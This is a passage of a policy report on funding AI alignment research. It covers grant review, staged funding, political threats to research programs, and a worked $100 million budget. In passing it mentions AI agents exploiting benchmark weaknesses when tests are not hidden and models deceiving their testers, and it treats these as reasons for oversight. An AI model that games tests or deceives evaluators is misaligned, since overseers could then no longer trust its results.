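The third-year review could end a center. In 1987 the visiting teams decided that two of the first six centers were still too much like ordinary academic research. NSF did not renew them after their first five years, but to protect the students it phased out the money, cutting it by a third in each of the next two years. Between 1985 and 2014, 8 of 64 centers failed a renewal review, enough to make the threat real but not so many that good researchers would stay away.

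Companies contributed about $35.8 million to the engineering centers over the first four years, against $100.2 million from NSF, according to GAO's *Engineering Research Centers* (1988). GAO surveyed 203 company representatives, and 168 replied. They had joined mainly for the type and quality of the research, and expected better recruits, not patents. The change they most often asked for was more influence over the research agenda. Companies that joined alignment centers would probably ask for the same, which is one way capability capture begins. Companies could advise the engineering centers, but NSF kept control of renewal.

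Later evaluations are favorable but limited. SSTI, an American nonprofit that follows technology policy, summarized NSF's assessment after ten years. Eighty percent of the companies that had worked with a center for eight to ten years said it had made them more competitive, but companies that had gained nothing would probably have left earlier. Employers also rated the centers' graduates as more productive than their other engineers. GAO pointed out in 1988 that reviewing centers one by one could not show whether they worked better than other ways of funding engineering, because nobody was making that comparison.

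Many of the centers have lasted, however. According to the ERC Association's *Status of ERCs by Year*, NSF had funded 80 centers by June 2025. Of the 57 that had completed their full term, about 77 percent were still running without the program's money. An earlier ERC Association study found that most such centers had shrunk and had less funding than before.

Supervision also became a burden. According to the association's history, the reporting rules grew too prescriptive, and new programs should avoid micromanagement. NSF added preliminary proposals in 1994, which helped lengthen the time from a call to an award from one year to as much as two. Two years is too long for alignment research, where the models under study may be obsolete by the time the work begins.

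### Reviewers, managers and the power to stop

Peer review usually favors the proposal with the best average score, but a manager with discretion can choose differently. Suppose three reviewers score one proposal 4, 4 and 4 out of 5, and another 5, 4 and 2. The first has the higher average, but the second has a strong supporter. In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney used internal records from the energy agency ARPA-E to compare its choices with those that reviewers' scores alone would have produced. Its program directors tended to pick proposals that divided reviewers, especially if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. As a result, ARPA-E funded more uncertain and more creative ideas.

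Alignment experts disagree about which problems are important, so averaging reviewers' scores may favor work that nobody objects to. But a program that prefers disputed proposals won't necessarily get better results, and RANN's applicants distrusted managers who chose alone. An alignment program could let managers overrule the scores if they give a written reason that outsiders can read later.

The power to stop a project also makes it safer to take risks. Suppose a program has 40 promising-looking proposals, each needing $1 million over four years. It pays every team $250,000 for the first year, then drops half and pays the other 20 teams the remaining $750,000 each. The total is

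40 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.75 = $25 million.

Without a review, the same money would have paid for 25 complete projects. The staged program therefore finishes more of the valuable projects among the 40 only if its reviewers keep more than 25/40, or 62.5 percent, of them. Choosing at random would keep 50 percent. If each dropped team also gets $250,000 so that its students can finish, the total rises to $30 million and the reviewers have to keep more than 75 percent of the valuable projects. A program should therefore stop projects only if its reviewers can judge first-year results reasonably well.

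Managers also have to attract the right researchers, which can be expensive. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers studied grant calls on specific topics from the US National Institutes of Health. He measured how close each call was to a scientist's earlier work and how the money on offer affected whether the scientist applied. Persuading scientists to move even slightly away from their usual subject took a lot of money. Myers also found that the calls attracted scientists who were more productive, which might more than make up for the cost.

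Myers's study covers biomedical scientists, and computer scientists may be more flexible, but it still suggests that calls for alignment proposals should build on what researchers already know. An economist who studies contracts can work on incentives for AI agents without learning a new field, and Britain's Alignment Project funded work of this kind. The result also supports funding doctoral students, who have less invested in another subject.

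### Whether anyone can pick good alignment proposals

In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested how well AI models could judge proposals for safety research. Experienced safety researchers compared pairs of proposed experiments, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The test used only the 92 pairs for which the researchers reported strong confidence in their judgments. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with these judgments 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time.

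Sixty percent of the 92 pairs is 55, and guessing would get 46 right on average. Guessing would get at least 55 right about 4 percent of the time, so the best of several models had a fair chance of reaching that score by luck.

If an expert is right with probability *p* and experts make independent mistakes, the majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

This gives 87 percent for the experienced researchers and 65 percent for a model at 60 percent. Real panels would gain less because experts who trained together tend to make the same mistakes, and three copies of one model would gain even less.

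Human reviewers are therefore the better choice for now, but 77 percent probably overstates how well they do in practice. The test left out pairs on which researchers lacked confidence, and a funder's hardest decisions are close calls. It covered only experiments, so it is no guide to choosing mathematical work. One reader in the online discussion of *TASTE* doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Most importantly, "right" here means agreeing with other experts, and nobody has yet checked whether the proposals experts prefer lead to better research.

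In the 1970s, NSF began testing how well its reviewers had predicted the outcomes of RANN projects. It asked some of the people who had reviewed the funded proposals to evaluate the finished work, and asked scientists who had not been involved to evaluate it too. An alignment program can easily do the same if it keeps every score. It should also fund a few proposals chosen at random from just below the cutoff. If they do as well as the winners, the reviewers are adding little near the cutoff, and the program can speed up that part of the process.

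Reviewers will also have to judge proposals written by AI. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals in four fields, using only literature available in 2025, and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models chose the same subjects as the researchers but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. In blind ratings, experts found the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in their chance of success. The comparison somewhat favored the researchers, whose work had already been good enough to publish. Still, clear writing used to be weak evidence that an applicant understood the problem, and reviewers can no longer rely on it. They would learn more from a short interview about the first experiment and what the team will do if it fails.

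### People or computing power

AI does much better when a score can replace judgment. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten problems that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, flattery and jailbreaks. The agents proposed training methods and data, and tried to improve several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general ability. This goal is close to the capability test that a grant program should use. Across the ten problems, the agents' strongest methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted.

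This is consistent with the poor results on judging proposals. When a test is quick and cheap, an agent can try hundreds of ideas and keep the best without knowing in advance which is good. But someone has to choose among ideas beforehand if results take three years or no benchmark exists.

Trying hundreds of ideas also produces false successes. If 200 useless methods each have a 1 percent chance of passing a benchmark by luck, two will pass on average. Requiring each to pass a second, unrelated benchmark with the same odds reduces the expected number to 0.02. The second benchmark has to stay hidden from the agents, or they may find methods that exploit its weaknesses. A method that works on one model may still fail on a newer or larger one.

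For work that has a good benchmark, there is therefore a good case for spending public money mainly on computing power, plus a few people to design hidden tests and check the results. Salaries should go to the researchers who decide what to measure, build the first test for a new failure, or work on theory. A grant call can ask each applicant whether a reliable test already exists. Those who say yes would compete mainly for computing power, and the others mainly for salaries.

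### Getting results to developers, regulators and standards bodies

Developers of advanced models will use an alignment method only if it works on their current systems at a price they will pay. A program should get an engineer at one or more of these companies to agree at the start to try the method, and should publish the results whatever the engineer concludes. Companies valued the engineering centers partly for their graduates. If a student spends four years on a method and then joins a developer, the staff there will learn it better from the student than from a paper.

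Regulators need requirements that an inspector can check. A law can usefully require developers to run a certain test and report the result, but it can't do the same for a model's good intentions. The Boston earthquake team was effective because it did studies for a committee already revising the rules. An alignment team could do the same for officials deciding what developers must report about their models. Before it spends most of its money, it should also look for rules that, like the Medicare rule, would keep its results from being used.

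Standards bodies, which write technical rules that companies agree to follow, need a procedure that gives the same answer in different laboratories. One grant rarely produces one, so NSF's argument for planning across a group of projects applies here. One team may invent a test, two others repeat it, and a fourth write the instructions. The program manager should budget for the repeat tests and the instructions from the start, since researchers gain little credit for repeating someone else's work. RANN estimated that it spent 7.5 percent of its fiscal 1973 budget on getting results used.

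### When to stop and when to hand over

An alignment program should publish its criteria for ending or transferring projects, so that its managers can act on them without seeming arbitrary.

| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| The team is working on something other than what it proposed | Hold back half of the next payment until the plan changes; end the project if the third-year review is still bad |
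| The method fails on newer models and the team can't explain why | End the project and publish the failure |
| Developers use the method and pay for improvements themselves | Stop public funding |
| AI agents match the team's results at lower cost | Pay for computing, and move the people to a problem without a benchmark |
| A rule or a cost outside the research prevents use | Pause, and take the problem to whoever controls the rule or the cost |
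| Another team has repeated the result on a newer model, and an agency has assigned staff to it | Hand over |

A program that ends a project should reduce its funding gradually, as NSF did with its two failed centers. Managers will be slow to end a project if they know students will suddenly lose their pay.

Handing over a project can hurt the program that started it. RANN lost the solar energy money along with the research, so its most successful work ended up shrinking its budget. An alignment program can limit the damage by agreeing in advance with the receiving agency on how the cost will shift. If a testing method costs $2 million a year to maintain, the agency could pay a third in the first year, two-thirds in the second and all of it from the third. The original program would spend another $2 million over the first two years and then have $2 million a year for new work.

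The agreement has to come early, because a project without a next funder can run out of money. RANN gave $164,000 to a board that coordinated research on Lake Tahoe. Before the award, NSF's program manager asked the applicants who would pay for the board afterward, and they pointed to their past success in raising money. By January 1975 the board had not approached any future funder and planned to wait for an evaluation in May. GAO concluded that someone should have contacted possible funders before NSF approved the project. The manager of an alignment grant can ask the agency or company most likely to take over the work to write down what evidence would persuade it to do so.

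## Protecting the program from political reversal

A program can fund good projects, get its results used and still lose its money because the government no longer supports it. A new majority in the legislature can close it. Legislators can leave it open but add a budget clause that makes officials afraid to fund a particular subject. An administration can cancel grants already awarded. The United States has a well-documented example of each.

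### Congress closes its own advisory office

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in October 1972 to tell legislators the likely effects of new technologies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, six senators and six representatives, half from each party, oversaw the office, which set out options without recommending one. Its budget grew from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to about $22 million in fiscal 1995, and it produced about 750 assessments and other papers.

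Republicans won control of both chambers in November 1994 and promised a smaller government. AIP's *On the Edge* (1995) reports that congressional leaders wanted to cut $200 million from the $2.4 billion Congress spent on itself. Closing the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) would supply about 11 percent of that cut. The office closed on September 30, 1995, and Congress provided $3.6 million for the shutdown.

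Conservatives had complained for years that OTA was biased. The worst dispute concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation praised OTA's quality controls but accused one OTA division of trying to discredit the plan. OTA's director asked three analysts to review the disputed study, and they advised against withdrawing it. Heritage considered them hostile to missile defense too. Rush Holt, a physicist and former congressman, later defended OTA, saying the technology clearly wouldn't work as claimed and that OTA had said so.

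The complaint about slowness is harder to dismiss. A report could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, who chaired the House Science Committee, said that many arrived after Congress had made its decision. But the outside review that made the reports trustworthy caused part of the delay.

Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee that proposed the closure, admitted that OTA had done good work but said GAO and the Congressional Research Service could do the same. Senator Daniel Inouye replied that GAO employed auditors and that the research service was busy answering members' requests. Later events support Inouye's view. GAO produced only 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. Congress then directed it to open a science office with plans for 140 analysts, close to OTA's old limit of 143 employees.

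Amo Houghton, a Republican on OTA's board, tried to save most of the office by cutting its budget to $15 million and moving it into the research service. AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995) describes a fight on the House floor that June, and the House voted to transfer OTA's functions. The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that the merger would damage the research service, and the transfer failed.

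The magazine Congressional Quarterly had called OTA "an easy kill" because it had no large constituency to protect it. Only committee chairs, the board and the director could start a study, so most members of Congress had never asked for one. Congress never repealed the office's founding law, so OTA could reopen if it were funded. The House included $6 million for this in its fiscal 2020 bill, but the final law left it out. Capitol Hill Citizen (2025) reports that 34 House Democrats asked for the same amount in May 2025.

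### The Dickey Amendment

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, funded research on gun injuries in the early 1990s. One study it funded, published in 1993, found that people who kept a gun at home were more likely to be killed there. The National Rifle Association then campaigned to close the CDC's injury research center.

In 1996 Congress kept the center but adopted an amendment by Jay Dickey, a Republican representative from Arkansas. The amendment barred the center from using its injury-prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control". Congress also redirected $2.6 million, the amount the center had spent on gun research the year before, to work on brain injuries.

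The amendment did not ban research, but Congress never defined what counted as promoting gun control, and the loss of $2.6 million suggested to officials that guessing wrong could lead to more cuts. The CDC almost stopped funding gun research. Congress extended the restriction to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in fiscal 2012. After the Sandy Hook school shooting, President Obama told the CDC to resume the research and asked Congress for $10 million, which it did not provide.

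David Stark and Nigam Shah measured the effect in the medical journal JAMA in 2017 by comparing federal research spending on the leading causes of death. They calculated that gun violence research would have received $1.4 billion between 2004 and 2015 if funding had followed the number of deaths. It received about $22 million, or 1.6 percent of that amount. The prediction is rough because deaths are only one reasonable basis for dividing research money, but no plausible adjustment would close a gap that large.

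In 2018 Congress stated that the CDC was free to study the causes of gun violence, but it provided no dedicated money. For fiscal 2020 it provided $25 million, split equally between the CDC and NIH, and kept the restriction on advocacy. Permission had made little difference without money set aside for the research. Dickey had changed his mind by 2012, when he and the former head of the CDC's injury center jointly called for more research.

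Congress could deter alignment research with a clause against promoting "restrictions on AI development". A program manager would then be unsure whether evidence that a new model deceives its testers counted as promotion. The manager could avoid the risk by funding other subjects, leaving researchers with no cancelled grant to challenge in court.

### NSF cancels grants by email

In April 2025 NSF announced new priorities and began ending grants that did not fit them. Six months earlier Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had published a list of 3,483 NSF grants he considered questionable. The New York Times' *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards* (2025) reports that the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting group, praised NSF for an early batch of 402 cancellations worth $233 million.

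NSF's list of terminated grants had reached 1,752, worth $1.4 billion, by May 21, according to COSSA's *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants*. The STEM Education directorate lost 839 grants worth $888 million, and the directorate for social, behavioral and economic sciences lost 320 worth $91 million, together about 72 percent of the money. Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* gives a broader count of more than 3,800 NSF and NIH grants ended or frozen during the year, with about $3 billion unspent.

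NSF said that the cancelled work included diversity programs, environmental justice and misinformation. AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025) reports that nearly 200 of the cancellations were instead part of a general termination of grants to Harvard. The Spokesman-Review describes a researcher named Fiesler who lost a grant for teaching people about AI, which Fiesler had thought was "totally safe". NSF gave no explanation, but Fiesler suspected that the word "misinformation" in the project's summary was responsible. Many alignment researchers study bias and deception, and those words could attract similar attention.

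NSF's *Updates on Priorities* (2025) explains how the agency terminated awards. NSF emailed the university that the award no longer served the agency's priorities. It said the researchers could not appeal because it had not accused them of any wrongdoing they could dispute. It would pay only costs incurred before the termination date. NSF also told applicants that it had no list of words to avoid, which suggests that many were worried about their wording.

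Researchers at the University of California sued NSF and two other agencies. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *Thakur v. Trump Litigation*, a law firm's account of the case, Judge Rita Lin ordered the agencies to restore the university's grants on June 23, 2025. NSF then suspended grants at UCLA on July 30. In the Northern District of California's *Thakur v. Trump* (2025), Lin ruled that indefinite suspensions also violated the order.

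The researchers later lost part of this protection. Lin had divided them into two groups, those who lost grants under presidential orders against diversity programs and those who received form letters without a specific explanation. An appeals court paused the protection for the second group in December 2025. *Thakur v. Trump* (2026), decided by the Ninth Circuit on May 26, reversed the injunction for the second group and upheld it for the first. Bloomberg Government's *Anti-DEI UC Research Grant Cuts Are Likely Unconstitutional* (2026) explains that the judges thought the diversity cancellations probably violated the First Amendment because the government was trying to suppress views it disagreed with.

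An alignment researcher would probably be in the weaker position. If NSF sent a form letter cancelling a project on verifying AI agents, the team would have trouble proving that the government disliked its opinions. The team could still claim that the government broke an agreement, but Feldesman's *Ninth Circuit Orders Reinstatement of Federal Research Grants* explains that such claims have to go to the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly awards money. Even if the team won there, it might not receive the money until after its students had left.

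Cobb reports in *Trump administration broke law by canceling DEI research grants, GAO finds* that GAO found the NIH grant cancellations violated the law requiring presidents to spend money as Congress directs. GAO made no such finding about NSF, and it cannot restore a grant itself.

Other funders could not easily replace the money. *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* (2026) reports that the Spencer Foundation, which supports education research, received five times as many proposals as before.

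### New names for the AI institutes

Britain and the United States both renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on February 14. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI, including child sexual abuse images.

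The institute expanded its alignment work after the change and launched the Alignment Project that July, under the same Labour government. Bias research disappeared from its main agenda, but loss of human control over AI fitted the new agenda. Alignment was easier to describe as a matter of security than of social harm.

The American change followed an election. President Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order when he took office in January 2025. In March, Wired reported that the US AI Safety Institute's new agreement with its research partners no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or fairness, and that the institute instead asked them to reduce "ideological bias" in models. On June 3 the Commerce Department turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as an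 excuse for censorship and regulation.

CAISI kept its predecessor's voluntary testing agreements with companies and its work on cybersecurity and biological weapons. It also took on assessing foreign AI systems and resisting foreign rules that burden American companies, and that September it published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models. Its public research therefore shifted from fairness and other social effects toward national security and competition with China.

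Alignment fared better than fairness. In its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, the White House argued that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular answer, which makes the model's behavior hard to predict and is a problem for military and other uses where lives are at stake. Besides the research program that became AI Forge, the White House called for the next national AI research strategy to prioritize interpretability, AI control and robustness, and proposed events where academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems. In the same plan, it told NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk.

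The Action Plan came with no budget, and AI Forge did not open until June 2026. But the same administration had endorsed several alignment subjects while cancelling grants on subjects it associated with its opponents. Nobody had shown that the cancelled research was worse, so its association with one party probably explains the difference.

### The CAISI bill and the clauses for fiscal 2027

Because no statute protects CAISI, the Commerce Department could change its name and duties without asking Congress. The House Science Committee voted unanimously on June 25, 2026, for a bill that would write the center into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorize $20 million a year for the center for fiscal 2027 through 2032 and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

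Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the bill, said the $20 million it would authorize was not enough. He proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. Congress provided up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, so $20 million would double the center's budget if appropriators provided the full amount. The White House has asked for more than that, $27 million for 2027.

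Obernolte is also working with a Democrat, Lori Trahan, on a larger bill that would put CAISI into law and override many state AI laws (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Combining the two could get the center approved sooner if the larger bill passes, but it would also tie a measure with unanimous committee support to one of the most disputed questions in AI policy. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 has to start again.

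Congress is also deciding how much control the White House should have over research grants. In May 2026 the White House budget office, OMB, proposed new rules for all federal grants. Political appointees would have the final say on awards, according to *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say* (Vergano, 2026). The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington think tank, adds in *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* (2026) that the appointees would check whether each competitive award advanced the president's priorities. Agencies could also cancel a grant at any time because their priorities had changed. NSF canceled grants this way in 2025, and the rules would make the practice routine.

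Congress blocked the rule for three months, until December 11. *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (Nonprofit Brief, 2026) reports that the Senate added the block to a temporary spending bill, which passed 90 to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House. President Trump signed it on September 2. NSF had planned to adopt similar terms on its own but dropped the plan in November, according to *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026).

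The Senate's spending bill for the rest of fiscal 2027 does not continue the block. The accompanying report rejects the White House's plan to close NSF's social science directorate and tells the agency to publish its funding calls on time, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation. The report also criticizes the administration for ignoring earlier limits on cuts to individual directorates. The House version has fewer protections and does not mention the closure.

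Instructions in a committee report do not bind an agency the way a law does, as NSF's 2026 cuts showed. OMB's rule did not take effect while the block was in force, so supporters of an alignment program should ask for protections in the law itself.

### Which defenses would have worked

The table gives a judgment on whether each common defense would have helped in the three American cases.

| Defense | OTA, 1995 | Gun research, 1996–2019 | NSF grants, 2025 |
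|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | No | Only with money reserved for the subject | Partly |
| Bipartisan or security framing | Possibly | Yes | For some subjects |
| Independent board | No | No | No |
| Grants that are costly to cancel | No | No | Yes |
| Funders in several countries | Very little | Very little | For some subjects |

A statute protects a program mainly from the executive. OTA had one and closed anyway because Congress stopped funding it. The White House's 2027 request for NSF shows the protection a statute can give. Widder points out that the request would close the social science directorate, which has no statute of its own, but only shrink the technology directorate, which Congress created by law. The technology directorate's funding would still fall 43 percent from its 2024 level. NSF also said in 2025 that it would keep running diversity programs required by law, though with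 new limits on how they worked.

An alignment statute should specify the research topics as well as the office, since the Commerce Department changed CAISI's topics when it renamed the office. The statute should also say that publishing a finding does not count as advocacy. A narrow ban on lobbying with grant money would reassure skeptics, and it would be clear to officials, who had to guess what the Dickey Amendment prohibited.

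Support from both parties would have helped gun research most. Congress restored the funding through a compromise in which Democrats got the money and Republicans kept the ban on advocacy. The law required OTA's board to be bipartisan, but many Republicans still thought the agency served Democrats, so it had too few defenders. More reports requested by Republicans might have won it enough support, particularly since the House came close to saving it.

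The security label has worked for alignment so far, but it may lead officials to treat results as confidential, as the US government already does with its tests of AI models, and to neglect harms that no enemy causes. The label could also lose its appeal if a later government came to see the work as military research. It is best to give more than one reason for the program. Unreliable AI is a problem for hospitals and small businesses as well as for the military, which legislators from many districts can understand.

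An independent board looks like much weaker protection after 2026. The National Science Board, which oversees NSF, normally has 25 members who serve staggered six-year terms, so that no president can quickly replace them. It did not prevent the 2025 cancellations. In April 2026 the White House dismissed all 22 members then serving, according to CBS News' *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing National Science Foundation* (2026). Widder traces part of the weakness to 2012, when Congress stopped requiring the Senate to confirm members. The seats were still empty in September 2026. Restoring Senate confirmation would let senators examine the replacements but would not stop a president from firing the board.

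Trustees of an independent nonprofit are safer from political reversal because the president does not appoint them. They could have kept paying researchers funded by the National Science Foundation in 2025 if the money had already been in the nonprofit's account. But this arrangement could not have helped the Office of Technology Assessment, whose only purpose was to advise Congress, which closed it.

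Making grants costly to cancel would have helped most in the NSF case. Committing a grant's full cost at the start, as an earlier section recommends, protects it from the next budget vote. But universities normally collect the money as they spend it, so if a grant is cancelled, the government keeps whatever is unspent. Suppose a four-year grant pays $250,000 a year and the agency cancels it after two years. Under the terms NSF used in 2025, the government keeps the remaining $500,000. If the agreement guaranteed a year of funding after any cancellation that wasn't the researchers' fault, the government would save only $250,000, and it would save nothing by cancelling after the third year.

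A guarantee of a fixed sum also suits the Court of Federal Claims, because the judges would only have to award the money. The guarantee should not apply when a team performs badly or does work it didn't propose. Otherwise, the program manager would lose the power to stop failing projects. OMB's rule could prevent agencies from offering such terms in future grants, which is another reason to put them in a statute.

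Alignment research is easier to move abroad than the work of Congress's advisory office or research on American gun deaths. Foreign funders could not have restored the office, although several European parliaments had set up similar ones by 1995 and kept them, and research on American gun deaths depends heavily on American records and hospitals. A proof or a training method is equally useful wherever someone develops it. If the United States cancelled a grant on the theory of training, a British or Canadian fund could support the same team or a similar one. But the Spencer Foundation's experience suggests that a large government's sudden withdrawal would overwhelm other funders. They should agree beforehand on a small reserve for cancelled projects and a quick way to adopt them without a full new application.

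### When a government should be able to change course

Elected governments are supposed to be able to change what public money pays for. NSF defends its own cancellations this way, saying it has always set priorities within the policies of Congress and the administration. Voters who dislike a research program have few ways to stop it other than elections, and managers of a program that no election can affect would have little reason to explain themselves. Alignment researchers can't fairly ask for permanent protection on the grounds that their subject is important, because researchers in every field believe that about their own.

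This argument gives a new government good reason to stop making grants on a subject, rewrite the topics or close the program by an open vote. It is a much weaker defense of cancelling a project halfway through, since the public has already paid for the early work and gets little from an unfinished study. It is weaker still as a defense of suppressing findings, because a voter who wants less spending on gun research has no obvious interest in making officials afraid to say what existing research found.

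Congress was entitled to close OTA, because legislators can choose their own advisers, and it did so after both sides had given their reasons in public. The decision may still have been a mistake, and the later expansion of GAO's science staff suggests that Congress missed OTA's advice. But the Dickey Amendment was a worse way to make policy, because officials had to guess how much research Congress wanted to stop.

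Insulating a program from politics can also leave it without the supporters it needs. OTA was independent of presidents and careful about its conclusions, but few members of Congress had a reason to fight for it. NSF's grants had less protection in 2025 than many people assumed, yet the congressional committees that know the agency best have repeatedly refused to make the cuts the White House wanted. *One federal research network got a reprieve. Others may not* (Mulkey, 2026) describes Congress rescuing an ocean research program in the same period, and ARPA-E has survived for similar reasons.

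An alignment program should let legislators from both parties ask it questions, and it should answer some of them within weeks, in a few pages, while longer studies continue. It can do this without letting legislators choose the grants. Those who have used the program's work will know enough to explain to a new majority why it should continue, or to say when it shouldn't.

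## A worked five-year program

Suppose Congress created an alignment program with $100 million a year for five years. The figures are illustrative, but the grant sizes, salaries and computing prices are close to what funders and companies paid in 2025 and 2026.

### Mission, host and staff

The law creating the program would include a short mission:

The program funds research that helps people find out whether an advanced AI system is doing what they intend, and keep control of it if it is not. It does not fund work that mainly makes AI systems more capable.

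The law would also name three research areas: supervising AI agents that may not be trustworthy, designing tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, and explaining why training gives a model particular aims. Managers could change the topics within an area, but only Congress could replace an area.

NSF would host the program because it already has reviewers and ties to universities, and it would approve every award. A nonprofit would work for NSF under a five-year agreement, as Riverside Research does for AI Forge. The nonprofit would employ the technical staff and keep the program's reserve in its own account. The law would have to let NSF pay the reserve to the nonprofit in advance.

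The program includes a nonprofit mainly because it can pay more than the government. The top salary at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is £145,000, according to the job notice for its *Misuse Red Team*. A pension contribution of 28.97 percent on a £74,605 base brings the package to about £167,000, or $222,000. Resolution's September 2026 notice for *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program* lists salaries from $236,000 to $930,000, so the nonprofit's lowest salary is higher than AISI's top salary and pension combined. OpenAI has advertised $295,000 to $500,000 plus equity for an alignment researcher.

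The program would have 12 senior researchers at about $400,000 each, including benefits, and 24 engineers, grant officers and other staff at an average of $225,000:

12 × 0.4 + 24 × 0.225 = $10.2 million.

That leaves $1.8 million of a $12 million staff budget for site visits, offices and security. At Resolution, $400,000 would pay for a scientist who can run a well-defined project, but not one who leads a whole field of work, so the program would depend on a few people accepting less than they could earn elsewhere. Hiring twelve people over two years is realistic; Resolution aims for 40 to 80 staff in that time.

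### The budget

Congress would provide $85 million a year and partners $15 million. No partner could give more than 10 percent of the total, and the largest, an AI company, would give the full 10 percent.

| Item | $ million a year | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | 54 | 36 new grants of $1.5 million, each lasting four years |
| Computing | 18 | $0.5 million for each new grant over its four years |
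| In-house team | 12 | 36 staff and their costs |
| Review and repeat tests | 6 | Halfway reviews, an outside evaluation, and other laboratories repeating the best results |
| Reserve | 10 | Finishing grants already awarded |
| Total | 100 | |

The program would award 36 grants a year, fewer than the 60 that Britain's Alignment Project awarded in one round, but each would be more than twice as large. It would commit the full cost of each grant and its computing at the start and release the money yearly.

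The computing share is close to the Alignment Project's. The UK government announced up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for that fund, equal to about 19 percent of its eventual £27 million. In March 2026 a one-year contract for an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, cost $2.35 an hour, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). At that price $18 million would keep

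18,000,000 / (2.35 × 8,760) ≈ 874

chips running for a year. From the fourth year the program would have 144 active grants, so each team would have about six. AI companies, by contrast, sign contracts for the equivalent of 24,000 to 48,000 newer chips. Teams could train small models and study open ones, but no grant of this size would let them train a frontier model. To study one, they would need its developer's permission.

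Computing prices are also hard to predict. Early in 2026, AWS raised the price of a reserved server with eight H200 chips from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour, as ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* reported. By August the price was $47.76, up 38 percent from the original, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*. IntuitionLabs found that the reserved H100 rate rose another 15 percent by October. At the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus.

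The program should therefore sign one-year contracts and renew half of them every six months. Relying on spare capacity would be cheaper in a surplus but risky in a shortage. When SemiAnalysis looked for clusters of just 64 chips, half the providers it asked had sold out. If prices rose 38 percent again, one year's $18 million of computing would cost $24.8 million, and the $10 million set aside for the reserve that year would cover the difference.

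The reserve would also pay for supervision after the last appropriation. Grants signed in year five would run for three more years, with 108 grants active in the first, 72 in the second and 36 in the third. At 12 grants for each senior researcher, that is 18 researcher-years. With one support worker for each, the cost is

18 × (0.4 + 0.225) ≈ $11 million.

Each of the following five shocks hits the original plan separately.

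### Congress cuts the money by 40 percent in year three

Congress provides $51 million instead of $85 million, so the program has $66 million with the partners' share. A House bill once proposed a slightly deeper cut for ARPA-E. The manager keeps the $18 million for staff and review, because 72 grants from the first two years still need supervision. Each new grant costs $1.5 million, plus $0.5 million for computing and about $0.28 million for its share of the reserve. The program can therefore make

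(66 − 18) / 2.28 ≈ 21

new grants instead of 36. The existing 72 continue as planned because the program has already committed their money. If it had paid them year by year, the same $72 million a year for grants and computing could have supported 144 teams at $0.5 million each, and a cut to $48 million would have forced it to drop 48 teams partway through.

The manager then has to choose which areas lose the 15 grants. Work on supervising agents should lose the most, instead of each area losing five, because companies are more likely to pay for it than for theory. If the cut lasts through year five, the program makes 135 grants instead of 180. Even if Congress ended all funding after year two, the $20 million reserve would cover the roughly $9 million needed to supervise the 72 grants until the last one finished.

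The warning would come months earlier, in the White House budget request and the House and Senate bills. The manager should advertise a range of 21 to 36 grants in that year's call and sign no more than 21 until the final bill passes.

### A new NSF director dislikes the program

Leadership will probably change during a five-year program, though the new leader need not be hostile to it. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute replaced an interim director with Henry de Zoete, who had helped set up the institute, according to UKTN (2026). Suppose instead that at the start of year three NSF gets a director who thinks alignment research is the companies' responsibility.

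The director can't merge the program into another unit or drop a research area, because the law names both, but delaying awards is easier. If NSF signs no awards for a year, $72 million for grants and computing sits idle, which gives Congress a reason to cut the budget. The appropriation should stay available for two years, so that a delay doesn't make the money expire. The law should also give the director 90 days to reject a recommended award in writing, after which the award takes effect.

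Cancelling existing grants is the more drastic option. At that point the 72 teams have $67.5 million of grant money left to receive. If the agreements guarantee one more year of funding after a cancellation without fault, the teams keep

72 × 0.375 = $27 million,

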